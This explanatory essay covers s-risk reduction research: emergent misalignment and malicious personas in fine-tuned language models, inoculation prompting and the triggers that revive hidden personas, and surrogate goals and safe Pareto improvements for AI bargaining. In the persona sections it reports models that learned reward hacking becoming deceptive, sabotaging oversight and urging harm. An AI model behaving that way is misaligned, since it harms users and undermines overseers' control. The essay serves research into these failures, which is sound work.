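Most AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue human values or intentions. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), Baumann proposed technical work aimed instead at designing advanced AI that reliably avoids s-risks. Such an AI would not carry out threats or create vast suffering as a means to some other end, and other agents would have no reason to threaten it.

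Fail-safe design is narrower than worst-case AI safety. It aims to make the failure benign if alignment fails. For example, it would succeed if an AI ignored human wishes but never simulated suffering minds. Worst-case AI safety also covers precautions in aligned AI systems, such as surrogate goals to deflect threats.

Baumann argued that preventing a few specific disasters should be easier than instilling the whole of human values. He also expected worst-case safety to stay neglected, because companies need AI that does what its users want in order to sell it, but have little commercial reason to guard against s-risks. He acknowledged that the hard part might be getting any reliable guarantee about advanced AI, in which case worst-case safety would be hardly any easier than alignment.

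DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work robustly reduces s-risks, for three reasons. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space without doing much about the suffering in it. A malevolent ruler could use alignment techniques to make a powerful AI obey him. And some progress on alignment could turn a complete failure into a near miss, which might cause more suffering.

However, an uncontrolled AI may be even worse. It might make its plans with the help of huge numbers of simulations that contain suffering, and it might be more willing to start destructive conflicts. Solving alignment would also give people time to think before they settle space. These are good reasons to want alignment to succeed, but it doesn't follow that each extra bit of alignment work helps.

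An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an s-risk occurs in 1% of futures with a completely misaligned AI, 0.1% of those with an aligned one, and 10% of those with a near miss. Out of 10,000 futures that would have had a misaligned AI, alignment work makes 1,000 aligned and turns another 200 into near misses. This prevents 12 s-risks from misaligned AI but adds 1 from aligned AI and 20 from near misses, so the total rises by 9. With 100 near misses the total would stay the same, and with fewer it would fall.

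Nobody knows the real numbers. In the comments on Baumann's post, one reader argued that the worst failures would not arise if no one tried to align AI. Another replied that people are already trying, so what matters is whether further effort makes near misses more or less likely, which could go either way. The reply seems right, and it favours work on preventing near misses over either promoting or opposing alignment research in general.

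### Personas in language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now approaches the problem by asking where malicious traits come from. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness among the traits that could make a powerful AI create suffering on purpose. CLR's researchers would much rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious. They study personas, which are bundles of correlated traits that a language model learns from its training text. If training brings out one trait in a bundle, the others may come with it.

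The best-known example comes from an experiment that staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran with outside researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code. Each request came with an answer that had a security flaw the user was not told about. The researchers then asked the models about other things. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, and others included malicious advice. In the worst cases, as many as 50% of answers were misaligned, according to the version that *Nature* published in 2026.

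In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter, as one would expect if training had brought out a character who deceives people.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues got a similar result by training GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as gaming the scoring of a poem. The model then produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Even training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, led it to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

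In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of models at OpenAI and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They also found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

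Later work suggests that these characters come from ordinary text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern caused up to 62% of a normal model's answers to be misaligned. Newer models are also vulnerable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, including the large Qwen3.5.

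### Inoculation and its limits

Developers can't always find the bad examples in their training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper from CLR, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction requesting the bad trait in front of the training examples, then left the instruction out when they used the model. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, often still in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less.

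The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. CLR reports that Anthropic has since found the method effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it.

But inoculation seems to hide a persona more than remove it. Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with the harmless instruction "You write secure code". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked for its name in the format of the 90 answers, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in seven out of ten models. When the researchers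 restored the inoculation instruction, however, the figure rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

Ordinary clean-up has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, and GPT-4o then passed the standard tests, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for a code-like format, compared with zero for the original model. When they instead trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, it gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on ordinary prompts and 31.2% with the code-like format.

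Researchers have made some progress on this. Training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs, which is closer to how companies use the method, cut the misalignment that the inoculation instruction triggered from 21.6% to 11.6%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) shows that a prompt is more likely to revive the bad behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces. That might help developers look for triggers before release. In another 2026 study, by CLR researchers and colleagues, training on clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts reduced the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data.

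### From a nasty chatbot to an s-risk

These percentages include answers that show no desire for people to suffer, so they aren't the chance that an AI has that desire. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control humans, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. For example, one of their models, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed quick money.

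An s-risk would also require an AI that has the power to cause suffering and keeps pursuing it for a long time. The malicious personas look too unstable to do so. Betley's models sometimes behaved well, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly. More capable systems may be more consistent, in which case it matters a great deal which persona they consistently adopt.

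CLR's *A case for model persona research* concedes that the research is a bet on the first powerful AI systems resembling today's. Heavy training by trial and error could erase personas learned from text or produce motives unlike human ones. It could also produce spite even if the training data contained no spiteful characters.

Still, the experiments weaken the argument that malice is extremely unlikely because an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Language models are trained on text about many villains, and people have accidentally made them act like villains while training them only to write code or to like unusual music. This makes accidental malice more plausible than it seemed in 2020, but its probability in a powerful AI is still unknown. Experiments on spite would be more informative than counting more bad answers, especially if they tested whether a model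 will accept a loss to hurt someone else.

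## Preventing threats and conflict between AI systems

An AI system without malice could still cause vast suffering on purpose by carrying out a threat. Someone who wants a concession will threaten whatever the other side most wants to prevent, and if the other side cares about suffering, the obvious threat is to create a great deal of it. The threatener would much rather get the concession than cause the suffering. But if the target refuses, the threatener may go ahead anyway, to protect its reputation or because it has irrevocably committed itself in advance. Baumann considers threats, as extortion or as part of an escalating conflict, one of the most plausible ways for worst-case outcomes to arise.

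### Why rational agents fight

Two sides that fight would usually both have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without the damage. Baumann's essay recommends Jesse Clifton's research agenda for CLR, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which discusses why rational agents might fight anyway. The agenda draws on the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of war: the sides can't divide what they are fighting over, they have private information about their strength, or they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

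Clifton thinks indivisible stakes are the least serious of these problems. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, a war would cost each of them 20, and one has a 60% chance of winning. On average, war leaves the stronger country with 40 and the weaker one with 20. If they let a simulation of the war that they both trust decide who gets the territory, the stronger country can expect 60 and the weaker one 40.

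This only works if the countries agree on the odds. If each country's private information suggests that it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. They could share this information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Even if they agree on the odds, the loser of the simulation may still attack unless something binds it to the result.

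Threats also depend on commitment. In a one-off encounter, carrying out a threat after the target has refused leaves the threatener worse off, so the target has good reason to ignore it. The threatener can make the threat credible by making it impossible to back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

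Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will race to make such commitments. An AI might modify itself, or build a successor that can't change its mind, and then prove to others that it has done so. The same abilities would make peace agreements easier to enforce, so it is unclear whether they would make conflict more or less likely overall.

### Laws against extortion

Countries already ban extortion, and Baumann thinks this has been fairly successful. He proposes legal research on how to keep such laws in force in radically different circumstances, and how to apply similar rules to nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actors such as AI systems. Where laws can't apply directly, he suggests norms and conventions, such as a UN convention against using AI to make threats. The laws would also have to cover all forms of suffering, or someone could legally threaten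 to torment a billion digital minds.

Threats by states are hard to prevent. The UN Charter has banned threats of force between countries since 1945, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty is void if a country signed it under such a threat. Yet nuclear powers still threaten each other. Bans on extortion work within a country largely because the police are stronger than the extortionist, but no police force is stronger than a great power. Threats by companies are easier to prevent because courts can already fine companies and could hold them liable for threats their AI systems make, though fines might not deter an AI that no company controls.

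Clifton also notes that the law typically doesn't let a threatener arrange to go to prison if he fails to carry out his threat. The law therefore punishes him for making the threat and also denies him one way of making it credible. An AI that can rewrite itself could make its threats credible without a court's help. Forbidding developers to build systems that bind themselves irrevocably to threats would address this more directly, but inspectors would need to be able to recognise such systems.

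### Clifton's research agenda

Clifton hoped to find technical and governance measures that would prevent catastrophic conflict and coercion between transformative AI systems, or between people using powerful AI tools. This belongs to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can get along with each other and with people when their goals differ. The agenda has six main parts:

- Strategy and governance: how power will be distributed when transformative AI arrives, and which distributions are safest.
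- Credibility: how AI systems could make believable promises and threats.
- Peaceful bargaining: strategies that avoid conflict and that rational agents would prefer to fighting.
- Current machine learning: whether today's methods can produce cooperative systems, and whether training AIs together makes them punish unfairness as people do.
- Humans in the loop: how people behave when they bargain with machines or supervise machines that bargain.
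- Foundations of rational agency: open problems in decision theory that affect how AI systems would treat each other.

Clifton builds on a result by Moshe Tennenholtz that shows how transparency could make cooperation possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program. This is too brittle for real use, since a trivial difference between two equally cooperative programs would make them betray each other. Clifton wanted researchers to find versions that work in general settings, including those where agents see only part of each other's code.

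Baumann also warns that research on preventing threats could do harm, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective. He adds that the most promising governance measures may have little to do with AI directly, and could just be improvements in international relations.

### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Baumann calls surrogate goals a particularly promising idea. Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of some resource. The target refuses 20% of the time, and the threatener then carries out the threat, in which case the target loses 30 units and the threatener loses 2. On average, the target loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 units and the threatener gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

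Now suppose the target lets an AI make its decisions and gives the AI the extra goal of protecting a worthless object, as if its destruction were as bad as the original harm. The threatener threatens the object instead. If the AI still refuses 20% of the time, the threatener's expected gain is still 7.6. But by the target's original values, the expected loss falls from 14 to 8, because a refusal now leads only to the loss of the worthless object.

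The AI has to concede as often as the target would have without the surrogate goal, although the target may be tempted to refuse more often now that it has little to fear. If its AI refuses 90% of threats against the object, the threatener expects 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it goes back to the original threat and the target's expected loss returns to 14.

Even then, the threatener in this example has no reason to prefer threatening the surrogate. Clifton suggests making that threat slightly less damaging for the threatener to carry out. If destroying the surrogate lowers the threatener's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, its expected payoff is 7.62, which gives it a small reason to switch. The threatener also has to believe that the AI will respond to the new threat as it would to the old one. This may be difficult, because outsiders probably can't easily identify an advanced AI system's goals.

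The timing of a surrogate goal also matters, because an agent that knows the goal will later absorb the damage may first commit itself to tougher demands. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads CLR's work in this area, compares this problem to moral hazard, in which people take more risks once they have insurance. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, he therefore favours adopting the surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands has a stake in the threats those demands provoke.

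In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can give in to threats against a surrogate goal as often as they give in to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios in which the surrogate goal is to prevent people from burning money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model acting for the owner should give in equally often in both cases.

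Two methods worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. The first was to fine-tune the model to respond to surrogate threats as it normally responds to ordinary ones. The second used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. The two methods matched the desired behaviour about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects.

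Keeping concessions unchanged therefore looks achievable in simple cases. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper came out. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts because even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. They measured only the target's responses, so the experiment doesn't show that a real threatener would trust a surrogate goal enough to target it instead.

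### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar independently. Oesterheld later developed a more general version with Vincent Conitzer.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine players who let representatives play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players could instead agree to limit the representatives' options and have them value outcomes differently. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves every player at least as well off as the default, no matter how the representatives would have played the original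 game. The players don't need to agree on what would have happened or on what a fair deal would be.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken:

| Choices | Original payoffs (player 1, player 2) | New payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
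| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players first agree what they will actually do after each pair of announcements, and then each announces "dare" or "swerve". If both announce "dare", they hold a lottery in which they have a 5 in 12 chance of really crashing and a 7 in 12 chance of both swerving. This gives each of them −2 on average instead of −9. They reach the other new payoffs through side payments and an extra move by player 2. This move is worth 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, who would never make it without being paid.

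Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In game theory, multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the player prefers. The argument assumes that players therefore make the same choices in both games, and that they never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does. These assumptions are reasonable for ideal players, but a person or a language model might well become bolder on hearing that a crash is now less likely.

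Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players make binding side payments made SPIs of this kind much more common. However, an SPI is only useful if the players can agree on which one to use, and payments tended to make this harder because the players had more gains to argue over.

An SPI can also be better than the default without being each player's best choice. A target might hope to do even better by committing never to give in. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, therefore looked for SPIs that each agent would have its own reasons to adopt. In their model, agents submit programs that can read each other and "renegotiate" when their demands conflict.

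In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if they can't agree, each tries to take over without using the device. This makes the conflict much less destructive.

Macé and colleagues' main result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* is that sufficiently transparent agents have individual incentives to use strategies that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred trade outcome. This minimum is low, since an agent dividing a resource might get very little of it, but the agent would avoid a catastrophic war.

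The proof assumes that the agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that they don't expect agents who reject the SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the argument doesn't need simultaneous commitment, but he is still checking this. He also wants to rework one of the paper's algorithms because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study SPIs based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be more practical than letting a rival read one's code.

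SPIs are also limited because they make the bargaining parties better off by those parties' own values, which may ignore everyone else. One of DiGiovanni's examples is an agreement to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If the simulation contained minds that could suffer, the agreement might create a new s-risk in the course of preventing another.

### How AIs could shut out SPIs by mistake

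CLR's current SPI agenda, published in April 2026, starts with a simple example of how bargaining can fail. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

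SPIs could make the resulting conflict less destructive, but AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. He expects the added risk to be minimal, but a safety team might reasonably hesitate to let an AI decide when it may change its values.

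CLR plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that could rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or misunderstand SPIs even after reading a definition. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out how to look for unambiguous mistakes. This restriction is sensible because experts still disagree about when an agent should accept an SPI, so a broader test could penalise a model for a defensible answer.

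The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes modest proposals to AI companies. It wants them to keep safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) possible where this takes little effort, for instance by putting good explanations of SPIs in training data. CLR held a workshop on its proposals in February 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Outside participants stressed the need for more conceptual work and for tests of clearly bad behaviour, and CLR included both in the agenda.

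### Would advanced AIs find SPIs unaided?

If SPIs are good for everyone involved, an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophic war should be clever enough to use one. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably do so, but he thinks the risk that they won't is too large to ignore, because early AIs or humans may already have made commitments that prevent it. He also finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though they may soon improve.

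Intelligence also doesn't remove the pressure to commit early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* points out that uncertainty about a rival's commitments can make it rational to accept only a narrow range of deals. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that an AI might deliberately avoid learning its rival's commitments so that the rival can't gain by committing first. If both AIs do this, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

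The objection does reduce how much the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can hope to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs would use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 95% of dangerous conflicts anyway, and CLR's work raises this to 96%. The work would still prevent a fifth of the remaining failures, which could be very valuable if those failures are catastrophic. But CLR itself says that some efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them, which is a good reason to start with tests and precautions that take little effort.

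### Broad and narrow strategies

Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk ranged from international relations to decision theory, but the center now spends most of its effort on safe Pareto improvements and model personas. The Center for Reducing Suffering has kept its work broad.

CLR's narrower focus has given it questions that experiments can help answer, such as whether a model responds to two threats in the same way. It is much harder to test whether a campaign for wider moral concern will reduce suffering centuries from now. But CLR's work will matter much less if AI doesn't shape the long-term future, or if powerful AIs never bargain in the way CLR has modelled. CRS's breadth gives it some protection against such mistakes, but the organisation is too small to pursue many projects in depth.

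The choice between these strategies depends partly on whether transformative AI is an exceptionally important lever. Baumann wrote in 2021 that it "may or may not be", but the evidence that AI will be important has since become much stronger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

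The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened its timelines that month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the date could easily be wrong. But it would be odd now to treat transformative AI as a remote possibility.

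Baumann's hedge is still reasonable if it is about what people trying to prevent s-risks can achieve, because AI could transform the world without giving a small charity much influence over how AI systems bargain. CLR says very limited capacity is holding back its SPI work, and in August 2026 it planned a four-week course to find and train more researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right, those researchers may have only a year or so to work out what AI companies should do and persuade them to do it.
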